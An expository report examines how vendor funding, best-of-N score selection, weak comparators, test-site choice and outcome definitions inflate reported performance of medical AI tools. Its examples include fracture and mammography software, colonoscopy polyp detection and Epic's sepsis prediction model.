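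The funded and unfunded studies also differed in how they checked the software and which products they tested. Two studies, both unfunded, checked it against CT scans, which show some fractures that are invisible on an X-ray. They had the lowest sensitivities, 0.42 and 0.72. If some of the funded studies had used CT, their sensitivity of 0.94 would probably have been lower. All six funded studies in the review tested one of two products, while the unfunded ones covered a wider range. Only their own developers had studied two further products, OsteoDetect and RBfracture.

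Husarek and colleagues also checked each study's methods for risk of bias, and counted industry funding as a risk. Five of the six funded studies had no other flaw. Five of the eleven unfunded studies had a problem with how they chose patients or decided which X-rays showed a fracture. The Cochrane reviewers found a similar pattern in drug trials.

In a second comparison, from breast screening, vendor involvement did seem to matter. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Mammadiagnostik* (Dietzel, Resch and Baltzer, 2025), a German review of AI in breast imaging, describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Yoon and colleagues that Baltzer also worked on. The meta-analysis compared the accuracy of AI with that of radiologists, separating studies that directly involved an AI vendor from those by independent institutions. The AI was about equally accurate in both groups, but the radiologists scored significantly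 worse in the vendor studies, so the AI's advantage was larger there.

A reader who looked only at the AI's accuracy would have concluded that vendor involvement made no difference. Dietzel and colleagues consider the radiologists' result implausible and attribute it to the vendors' influence. Their suspicion is reasonable, since whoever designs such a study chooses the radiologists, the scans and the reading conditions. But vendors' studies may have used harder scans for some other reason, and the comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

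Few studies have yet compared results directly by funder. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and tested whether accuracy varied with study design, region or publication year, but did not group the studies by funder. Neither the fracture comparison nor the breast-screening one holds the product fixed, as Oostrom did with pairs of drugs. The evidence that vendors' AI studies report better results than independent ones is therefore much more limited than the evidence for drugs, and it suggests that most of the bias may not be in the AI's own accuracy figure.

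### Randomised trials of AI

It is harder to repeat a randomised trial until the result is favourable than to do the same with a test on old scans. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, collected 86 such trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Seventy (81%) had a favourable result on their main outcome. In 65 of these, the AI was significantly better than the alternative, and the other five showed that it was no worse, which was all they aimed to show.

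This rate is high compared with the 356 trials from leading medical journals described earlier, in which 41% to 44% of treatments showed a benefit on the main outcome. Investigators usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, so if all 86 AI systems had worked exactly as well as hoped, about 80% to 90% of the trials would have succeeded. The observed rate therefore suggests that either nearly all the systems worked at least that well or some failures are missing.

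The figures from Han and colleagues give little support to the idea that trials succeeded so often because researchers tested AI on easy targets, such as spotting more polyps during a colonoscopy. Trials whose main outcome was detection or diagnostic performance succeeded 76% of the time, while those that measured patient care, symptoms or doctors' decisions succeeded 88% of the time. However, the trials were small, with a median of 359 patients, and 63% took place at a single centre. Small trials cost little to run and are easy to abandon. Four groups, three of them companies, also produced 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials.

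Eight of the 16 unfavourable trials found a significant improvement on a secondary outcome, so 78 of the 86 papers (91%) contained at least one positive finding that a vendor could quote.

More recent trials of AI in heart disease report a benefit somewhat less often. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) searched up to April 2026 and found 31 randomised trials, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. With so few trials, the difference from 81% could be chance, and the medical field is also different. This count gives equal weight to a British trial of AI stethoscopes, which covered 1.55 million people (92% of all the patients in the review) and found no significant effect on new diagnoses of heart failure, and an American trial with a sample of 37, which found that a heart-scanning device saved 28 seconds. Ong and colleagues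 collected information on who funded the trials, but had too few comparable trials to analyse subgroups or test for publication bias.

### Registered trials without results

Researchers can look for unpublished failures by checking which registered trials later report results. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with the American and European registers in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*. They found 3,710 trials and observational studies of AI in health care registered by the end of 2023, of which 1,106 were complete. Of the completed studies, 101 had results on the register and 380 had results in a journal article, including 26 that had both. In total, 455 completed studies (41%) had results in at least one of the two places.

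The 41% could be too low, because He and colleagues matched articles to trials by registration number and would have missed any article that did not give one. Some trials had also finished too recently to have published results. The figure could also be too high, because they searched for articles from all 3,710 trials, so some of the 380 may come from trials that the register did not list as complete. Han and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only nine of 627 registered AI trials were readily identifiable as published. That count apparently included trials still in progress, so the 41% is the better guide. By either figure, most registered trials of AI have no public result, and nobody knows how many of them failed.

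In the data from He and colleagues, trials led by hospitals or universities without any commercial funding made up 61% of registered trials but only about half of those with results. The remaining trials, which include the commercial ones, were therefore about one and a half times as likely to have a public result, though they may have been more likely to finish. Disappointing trials can go unpublished because a university team loses interest, as well as because a company hides them.

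Results can also go missing between the register and the article. Of the 28 articles that He and colleagues could compare with a register entry, none agreed with it fully. Fifteen reported selectively, for example by including fewer outcomes than the register or only a subgroup of the patients. Six articles differed from the register on the main outcome, 16 on harms and 19 on secondary outcomes. The register entries contained 309 outcomes and the articles 110. Some of these differences are harmless, since a journal article has less room than a database and the researchers counted any mismatch as a discrepancy. The differences on harms are more worrying, because He and colleagues found that articles tended to understate how often harms occurred.

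Registers cover only a small part of the literature. Of 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings, He and colleagues found a registration number in 1,863, or 6.6%. Many of the others were probably studies of stored data that no rule requires anyone to register, so there is no list to check for unpublished ones.

### The best of 27 tries

A company can also select results before anything reaches a journal. Suppose a vendor tests N equally good versions of a system once each and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus random error with standard deviation σ. The published score is a real measurement, but on average it exceeds the true value, by at most σ√(2 ln N).

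Let X₁, …, X_N be the errors and M the largest of them. For any positive t, e^(tM) is one of the terms e^(tX₁), …, e^(tX_N), so it cannot exceed their sum. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), and the sum averages N times that. Since e raised to an average is never more than the average of e raised to each value, t times the expected value of M is at most ln N + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the expected value of M by (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

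The bound holds even if the errors are related to each other. If they are independent, the expected gain can be calculated exactly, and it is smaller.

| Versions tested | Expected gain from luck alone | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 2.57σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |

The gain grows quickly at first and then slowly. Four tries give about half the gain of 27, so a vendor can benefit without a large testing programme.

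Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and did not require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Over the same period, Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories.

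The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of contests, but scores on the leaderboard are close enough that it could move a model up several places.

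Meta's versions were presumably not identical, which makes the effect harder to interpret, because choosing the highest score then selects for quality as well as luck. Suppose the true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error is 11 points. The best of 27 versions would then score about 37 points above the average version, of which 24 would be real improvement and 13 luck. A company that sells the winning version has misled its customers by only the 13 points of luck. If it sells a different version, customers also lose the 24 points of real improvement. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the model on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

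The luck should also fade if a model keeps collecting votes after its release, because new votes are unlikely to repeat the old errors. A figure in a brochure is not updated in this way.

Singh and colleagues disclose a competing interest. The lead authors work at Cohere, which sells language models that compete with Meta's and Google's, and some of them had entered models on the site. The count of 27 versions comes from votes they sampled on the site, and they consider it conservative because Meta tested another 16 versions on a separate leaderboard for images. Their simulated gains are less useful because they are inconsistent. In one place the paper puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points, and in another it puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. The test with identical copies is a better guide to how much luck affects scores.

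A vendor would usually test every version of a hospital system on the same patients, so the errors in the versions' scores would be correlated. Suppose ten versions all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 50 cases and 450 non-cases. The standard error is then about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the best version would score about 0.86 on average. If the errors of any two versions had a correlation of 0.75, the best would score about 0.83. This is still enough to change a ranking of products, even though no figure in the vendor's report would be false.

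Academic researchers with no product to sell can also overstate performance by choosing the best result. One study in the mammography review by Ciurescu and colleagues tested several AI systems on the same women. The first version of the review used the best system's AUROC, 0.956. After peer reviewers commented, Ciurescu and colleagues switched to the middle system's AUROC, 0.922, because using the best performer biases the pooled estimate upwards.

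Selection can also happen over time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which companies' models take noisy tests every month and a company's published score changes only when the new result is higher. Under that rule, a model that never improved would after 40 months have a published score about 2.2 standard errors above its true score. The simulation assumes this rule and does not test whether companies follow it. It also shows that longer tests reduce the problem, since four times as many questions would halve the standard error, and with it the gain from picking the best result.

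### Payments to clinicians

Companies can also influence the people who use, recommend and study their products. American law requires makers of drugs and devices to report payments to clinicians. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) matched these reports to the FDA's list of AI devices. Between 2017 and 2023, companies paid $59.3 million to 46,315 clinicians in connection with these devices. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, and from 0.43% to 1.01% of all payments related to medical devices.

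These sums are mostly modest, at about $1,280 per clinician over seven years, and 97% of the recipients received food or drink. The money was also concentrated in a few specialties. About 75% of heart rhythm specialists who treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received a payment, compared with 8% of diagnostic radiologists. Three companies that sell heart and surgical equipment, Biosense Webster, Medtronic and NuVasive, paid a third of the total. Some of the money was therefore probably spent on ordinary marketing of equipment that happens to contain AI.

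Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors were substantially more likely to use implants from companies that had paid them. They did not examine whether payments affect what clinicians publish about AI, and they left out research payments, the kind most likely to influence a study. Clinicians at teaching hospitals were more likely to receive payments than those elsewhere, after adjustment for hospital size and other features. Since teaching hospitals also do much medical research, some evaluators of AI devices have probably received money or meals from the companies that make them. Sorting studies only by funder would treat these evaluators' work as independent.

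## What the system is compared with and on whom it is tested

A sponsor can also influence a result before the study starts. A product will look better if the study compares it with a weak alternative, tests it on easy or familiar cases, or takes place where staff get more supervision than in ordinary use. The standard checks for risk of bias can miss these choices, as they can miss the industry bias described in the Cochrane review.

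### A weak comparator

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling new antipsychotic drugs and testing them against competitors' drugs. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 of these head-to-head trials, 33 of them company-funded. They hid the drug names and doses in 30 abstracts from the company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug had done better. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%).

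California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* describes nine trials of the same two drugs that reached contradictory verdicts. Eli Lilly funded five, and all five favoured its own drug, olanzapine. Janssen funded four, and three favoured its own drug, risperidone.

Heres and colleagues looked for design choices that could explain this, and the clearest was the dose of the rival drug. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Janssen's own trials typically allowed 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors consistently used higher doses, up to 12 mg in several trials. Some trials against olanzapine stopped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. The choice of patients could matter too. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs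 came to trial, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. Few reports stated whether the trial excluded them.

Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Oostrom later found that sponsored and other trials used similar doses, and that the sponsorship effect for antipsychotics was too small to distinguish from zero, which gives some reason to doubt that they did. Both findings can be right, because Heres and colleagues counted verdicts in abstracts, and a company can present a small advantage as a win by leading with the outcomes that favour its drug. But the doses are better evidence that a sponsor could weaken a comparator than that this caused the 90%.

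For an AI tool that assists people, the comparator is usually the same kind of worker without the tool, and a less skilled worker leaves more room for improvement. (Many claims about office and customer-service tools have no comparator at all.)

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for these effects because researchers have run many randomised trials of AI there. During the examination, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

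The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports the results of Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024), who pooled 44 randomised trials. In *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies of ordinary practice, with 9,782 patients.

| | Randomised trials | Routine practice |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 44 | 8 |
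| Adenoma detection rate with AI | 44.7% | 44% |
| Adenoma detection rate without AI | 36.7% | 38% |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) | 1.11 (0.97 to 1.28) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy, with and without AI | 0.98 and 0.78 | 0.93 and 0.79 |

Patel and colleagues concluded that the software does not improve detection in routine practice, but their results seem to support a weaker conclusion. The gain was 8 percentage points in the trials and 6 in routine practice, and the interval for routine practice includes both the trials' risk ratio of 1.21 and no gain at all.

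The disagreement between the routine studies is more troubling than their average. According to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice*, a third of them had results favouring examinations without AI, whereas none of the randomised trials in an earlier pool did. Patel and colleagues rated the certainty of their own evidence as very low.

### Why the studies disagree

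#### Doctors who know the software is on

Endoscopists can see whether the software is on, and those who hope to show that it works may look more carefully when it is. Taking part in a trial probably makes doctors more careful in general, but that would raise detection in both groups. The trials overstate the benefit only if doctors try harder in the AI group. This is plausible and hard to rule out, because doctors have to see the boxes the software draws on the screen in order to use it.

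#### Doctors who leave it off

In a trial, doctors use the software whenever it is randomly assigned, but in ordinary practice it is often optional. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) studied a Melbourne hospital that made Olympus's Endo-AID software available for all planned examinations from July 2023. Two of the seven endoscopists always used it, four used it in at least half of their examinations, and one never did. If the software adds 8 points when it is on, and doctors turn it on in 60% of examinations, a study that compares examinations by whether the software was available will find a gain of about 5 points.

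#### Comparisons with the past

Many routine studies compare results before and after a hospital bought the software, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Among the four Melbourne doctors who used the software most of the time, the adenoma detection rate rose from 29.0% to 41.9%, more than would be expected from the trials. But these doctors did 393 examinations in the earlier period and 105 in the later one. Across the hospital, patients were also about four years older in the later period, and the median procedure took 23 minutes, up from 18.

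When Rao and colleagues excluded examinations done to investigate symptoms or abnormal tests, these four doctors' detection rate rose from 47% to 50%, which chance could easily explain. Their figures imply that the rate in the excluded examinations rose from about 20% to 36%. The software may be most useful for those patients, or the hospital may have been examining different patients by then. An analysis of the whole hospital that adjusted for age, reason for the examination and duration still found higher odds of detection after the software arrived (odds ratio 1.47, interval 1.07 to 2.01).

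Before-and-after comparisons can give odd results. The two doctors who always used the software saw their detection rate fall from 64% to 58%, while the number of adenomas they found per patient more than doubled, from 0.90 to 2.08. That number rose by about a quarter in the randomised trials, so the software alone is unlikely to have caused the doubling.

Other studies of routine practice also report gains. In *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, the combined detection rate of three doctors at a rural American hospital rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, but the rise was statistically significant for only one of them. This was another before-and-after comparison. Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, avoided that problem by matching Korean patients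 examined with and without AI in the same twelve months, and they also report a higher rate with AI. However, matching can adjust only for recorded differences, and one of the paper's listed affiliations is a medical software company.

#### Doctors who are already good

The gain also depends on how much the doctors would have missed without help. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools trials of the doctors with the most to gain. Trials with experienced doctors have often found little gain. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada,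 the rates were 38.4% and 37.7%.

These trials were small. The second had 497 patients, and its result is consistent with anything from an 8-point loss to a 9-point gain, so it does not contradict the pooled trials. Still, a vendor that wanted to show a large gain would have a better chance if it ran its trial where doctors miss a lot.

#### Small growths

Whether the software helps also depends on which growths are counted. According to MDedge's *Value of AI-Aided Colonoscopy on Advanced Neoplasia Detection Unclear*, the 2024 pooled analysis found a small increase in the share of patients with an advanced neoplasia (a cancer, or a growth more likely to become one) but no difference in the number per colonoscopy. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection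 rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup, mainly because doctors found more tiny adenomas there. Under American guidelines, those patients would then need more frequent check-ups.

Doctors using AI also remove more polyps that would never have become cancer. In a pooled analysis of randomised trials, they removed 0.52 of these per colonoscopy with AI and 0.34 without (Medical Xpress, 2023). The increase of 0.18 is nearly as large as the increase in adenomas (0.20), so patients have roughly one extra harmless polyp removed for every extra adenoma. Removing small adenomas may still prevent some cancers, but it is hard to tell how many from a higher detection rate.

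### A sponsor's own null result

Medtronic sells GI Genius, one of the most widely studied of these products. A 2026 analysis of 48 trials, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, estimates that it raises the adenoma detection rate by 15%. Medtronic also funded one of the larger trials, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly assigned 3,213 people in Spain, all of whom had tested positive for blood in their stool, to a colonoscopy with or without the software.

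The main outcome was the share of patients with an advanced neoplasia. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that this share was 34.8% with the software and 34.6% without it, and that the adenoma detection rate did not differ. With about 1,600 patients in each group, a gain of more than about 3.5 points in this share is unlikely. 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection does not improve neoplasm detection with colonoscopy* suggests that the software may not have helped because the doctors already had a high detection rate without it.

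This trial had a strong comparator and a main outcome that matters to patients, and it found no benefit even though the vendor paid for it, so sponsorship does not determine the result. The trial is weaker evidence about how often sponsors choose such designs or how many disappointing trials go unpublished. A randomised trial this large would also have been difficult to suppress.

### Familiar and easy test cases

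A system tends to do better on data from the place where it was developed. Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, reviewed 44 studies of software that detects fractures on CT scans. The software found 94% of fractures when the test scans came from the team or hospital that developed it, and 85% when they came from elsewhere. Specificity was about the same (91% and 92%).

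The choice of patients seemed to matter less. The software found 85% of fractures in studies that took patients as they came and 89% in studies that left some out, such as people with metal implants. It found the most, 93%, in studies that did not explain how they had chosen patients, which is not reassuring. However, the intervals around these figures overlap, and the reviewers did not test the differences statistically.

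The reviewers also identified 14 commercial products on the market but had usable accuracy figures for only three. In nine tests, all on scans that the developers had not supplied, these three products together found 77% of fractures (interval 67% to 84%), compared with 88% for experimental software.

The review compares products with experimental software, not with what their vendors advertise, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure how much vendors exaggerate. Many of the experimental systems had the advantage of familiar scans. All three products also look for fractures of the spine, which the reviewers found to be the hardest region, with a sensitivity of 82% compared with 92% for ribs. HealthOST, the product with the lowest sensitivity, found 68% of fractures in its only test, which was one of six studies in the review that reported industry funding.

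#### A sepsis model with no vendor

Performance can drop sharply at a new site even with no vendor involved. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested an academic model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to six hours ahead. Some of them had built the model from the records of American intensive-care patients. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on American patients held out of its training, but 0.67 when they ran it without retraining on 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

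With the cut-off set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the model would sound a false alarm on a ward about every four hours based on the American data and about every two hours based on the Berlin data.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers identified sepsis. The Berlin records had no laboratory cultures, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. They had also tested the same kind of model on three other collections of records, two European and one American, where the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.10. The drop in Berlin was larger, but some drop seems to be normal.

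Do and colleagues also show how a choice of easy cases can raise a score. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers score the model's predictions from before the sepsis began. A patient without sepsis has no such cutoff. If the researchers score everything up to discharge, they include the last hours of the stay, when the patient is well and easy to recognise as low-risk. If they instead stop at a point that matches when another patient's sepsis began, the task gets harder.

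On the American data, this change lowered the AUROC by 0.06 when the model made hourly predictions, and by 0.14 when it made a single prediction six hours ahead. In Berlin it made little difference, so under hourly scoring the gap in AUROC between the two countries shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11. Both methods are common, and for hourly predictions Do and colleagues prefer the easier one because it resembles how a ward would use the system. A vendor could therefore choose the more flattering method and defend it in good faith.

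### Telling bias from a change of setting

Suppose a vendor advertises an AUROC of 0.85 and an independent team at another hospital measures 0.70. The academic sepsis model's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.17 when it moved to new settings, and a similar drop would put the vendor's system between 0.68 and 0.78. The independent result is within that range, so the change of setting is enough to explain the drop without sponsorship bias. If the team had measured 0.60, at least 0.08 of the drop would need another explanation, which could be bias or an unusual hospital. The range is only a rough guide because it comes from one kind of model and four sets of records.

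A fairer test compares sponsored and independent studies done at new sites. The move to a new hospital affects both groups, so a consistent difference between them is more likely to come from the sponsor. This comparison is difficult because results at new sites vary so much. The CT review includes four tests of C-Spine, Aidoc's software for detecting broken bones in the neck. None of the four reported industry funding, and the share of fractures found ranged from 55% to 90%. The updated version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in four American health systems, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

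The standard deviation of the four C-Spine results is about 14 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 130 sponsored and 130 independent tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 5 points, and about 33 of each to detect a bias of 10 points. Four results give only a crude estimate of the variation, but no single product has been tested nearly as many times as this would require. One disappointing local test can therefore help a hospital a lot in deciding whether to use the product, but it is very weak evidence on whether the vendor's figure was biased.

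A vendor could also retest the system on new patients at the hospital where it got its original figure. If the score falls there too, the original figure was probably due to luck or selection. If the score holds there but falls elsewhere, the setting is more likely to be the cause. This works only if the software and the hospital's patients have stayed much the same.

Sometimes the two causes overlap, because the sponsor picked the setting that made its product look good. If doctors working without AI consistently find fewer adenomas in vendors' trials than in independent ones, vendors are probably choosing weaker comparators. This may have happened in the breast-screening studies where radiologists scored worse when a vendor took part. Before it buys, a hospital can compare its own doctors' detection rate with the rate in the control group of the vendor's trial. If its doctors already find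 adenomas in 60% of patients, it should expect less than the advertised gain, even if the trial was run honestly.

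## What counts as a correct answer

Two tests of the same software at the same hospital can also give very different figures, depending on what counts as a true case, whether the test counts patients, alerts or single predictions, and which cases are left out. Whoever runs the test usually makes all of these decisions. Epic's sepsis model is a useful example because several outside teams have tested it under different rules.

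Sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing, and clinicians often become certain only afterwards. Evaluating a sepsis alarm therefore requires a rule for determining from patient records who had sepsis and when it began.

### The first version of Epic's model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a formula that turns items in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation and in results the company reported with researchers from other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

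*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off, the model sent alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the septic patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap seems to come from the definition of sepsis. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, on two problems with Epic's definition. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore built to predict when clinicians would recognise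 sepsis, and a septic patient whom everyone overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. This explanation also fits a study by Cull and colleagues, cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). That study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic did, and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. It took place at a different hospital, though, which may account for some of the difference from Michigan's result.

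#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan result. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher cut-off, and that hospitals are supposed to tune the system before using it.

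AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so the choice of cut-off cannot explain the 0.63. Michigan's cut-off of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more septic patients than the 67% missed at 6.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these septic patients, who had not received antibiotics within three hours of the start of sepsis. The Michigan team used the same patients as evidence against the model, because they made up only 7% of all 2,552 septic patients, which sounds very poor.

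However, most septic patients got their antibiotics in time and did not need the model's help. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed were treated promptly, which leaves about 680 who were not. The model flagged another 183 late-treated patients, or 21% of the roughly 870 in total. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as writing that the model identified only 7% of the septic patients "who were missed by a clinician", but that figure uses the wrong denominator and makes the model look about three times worse than it was on this measure. An independent team can mislead by understating a model's performance as easily as a vendor can by overstating it. Still, the model flagged about 38 stays for each late-treated patient it found.

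The number of false alarms also depends on what is counted. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff have to check about eight patients to find one case, the figure Karandeep Singh gave. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what seems to be the same rule of one alert per patient. If staff instead checked a patient every time the score passed the cut-off, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case.

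### Predictions made after clinicians already knew

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version again at Michigan on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They kept the patients, definition of sepsis and cut-off the same, and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
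|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert that comes after the order is correct but gives the clinician no new information. Before the first order, the model did no better than guessing.

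Quoting an AUROC to the public can mislead, as the 0.87 shows. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes this score as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. The alarm went off for 79% of septic patients, and 16% of alarms were right, but a hospital administrator could reasonably take the 87% for either figure.

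Kamran and colleagues suspect that Epic's model relied on clinicians' orders, since antibiotics were one of its inputs. To test this, they built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop could reflect how little information is available early in a stay, and the rest may come from the orders.

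The 0.62 probably understates the model's accuracy somewhat. Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score. Patients who became septic did so after a median of five hours, so they had only a few scores before then. The others stayed for a median of 86 hours and had much longer to reach a high score by chance. The figures 0.47, 0.62 and 0.87 are best read as measures of different things, and none of them as the model's true accuracy. For a hospital that wants early warning, the scores from before the first order matter most, but a standard evaluation does not separate them out.

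### The second version, where the vendor's figure held

Since then, Epic has often replied to critics that they tested an old product. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a 2026 review by researchers at Northwell Health, who pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65 and was one of three tools, out of five, whose average was below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson answered that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and pointed to an independent test of the current one.

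The reply is fair but incomplete. The old figures still describe a product in wide use, since more than 100 health care organisations were using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 on the second.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the test that Epic cited, covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Epic released the second version of the model in 2022 and let hospitals retrain it on their own records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, though Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The independent range was 0.82 to 0.92, which supports Epic's figures. The researchers included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so the agreement is hard to attribute to evaluators who favored Epic.

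The second version also seems to have fixed the worst fault of the first. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version, run silently on the same patients, did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

Part of the agreement comes from using the same rules as Epic. Both used Sepsis-3, a common research definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time clinicians order a culture and start antibiotics. Both also followed Epic's advice on which early scores to ignore. Using the vendor's rules is a better way to find out whether its figure is accurate than whether the alarm would help a nurse.

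#### Why most alerts were still wrong

The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients it could have caught. At those cut-offs, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The lowest figure comes from Michigan, and anyone can reproduce it from three numbers. Sensitivity was 0.60, specificity was 0.83, and 4.1% of the patients had sepsis. Together they give the positive predictive value (PPV):

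PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

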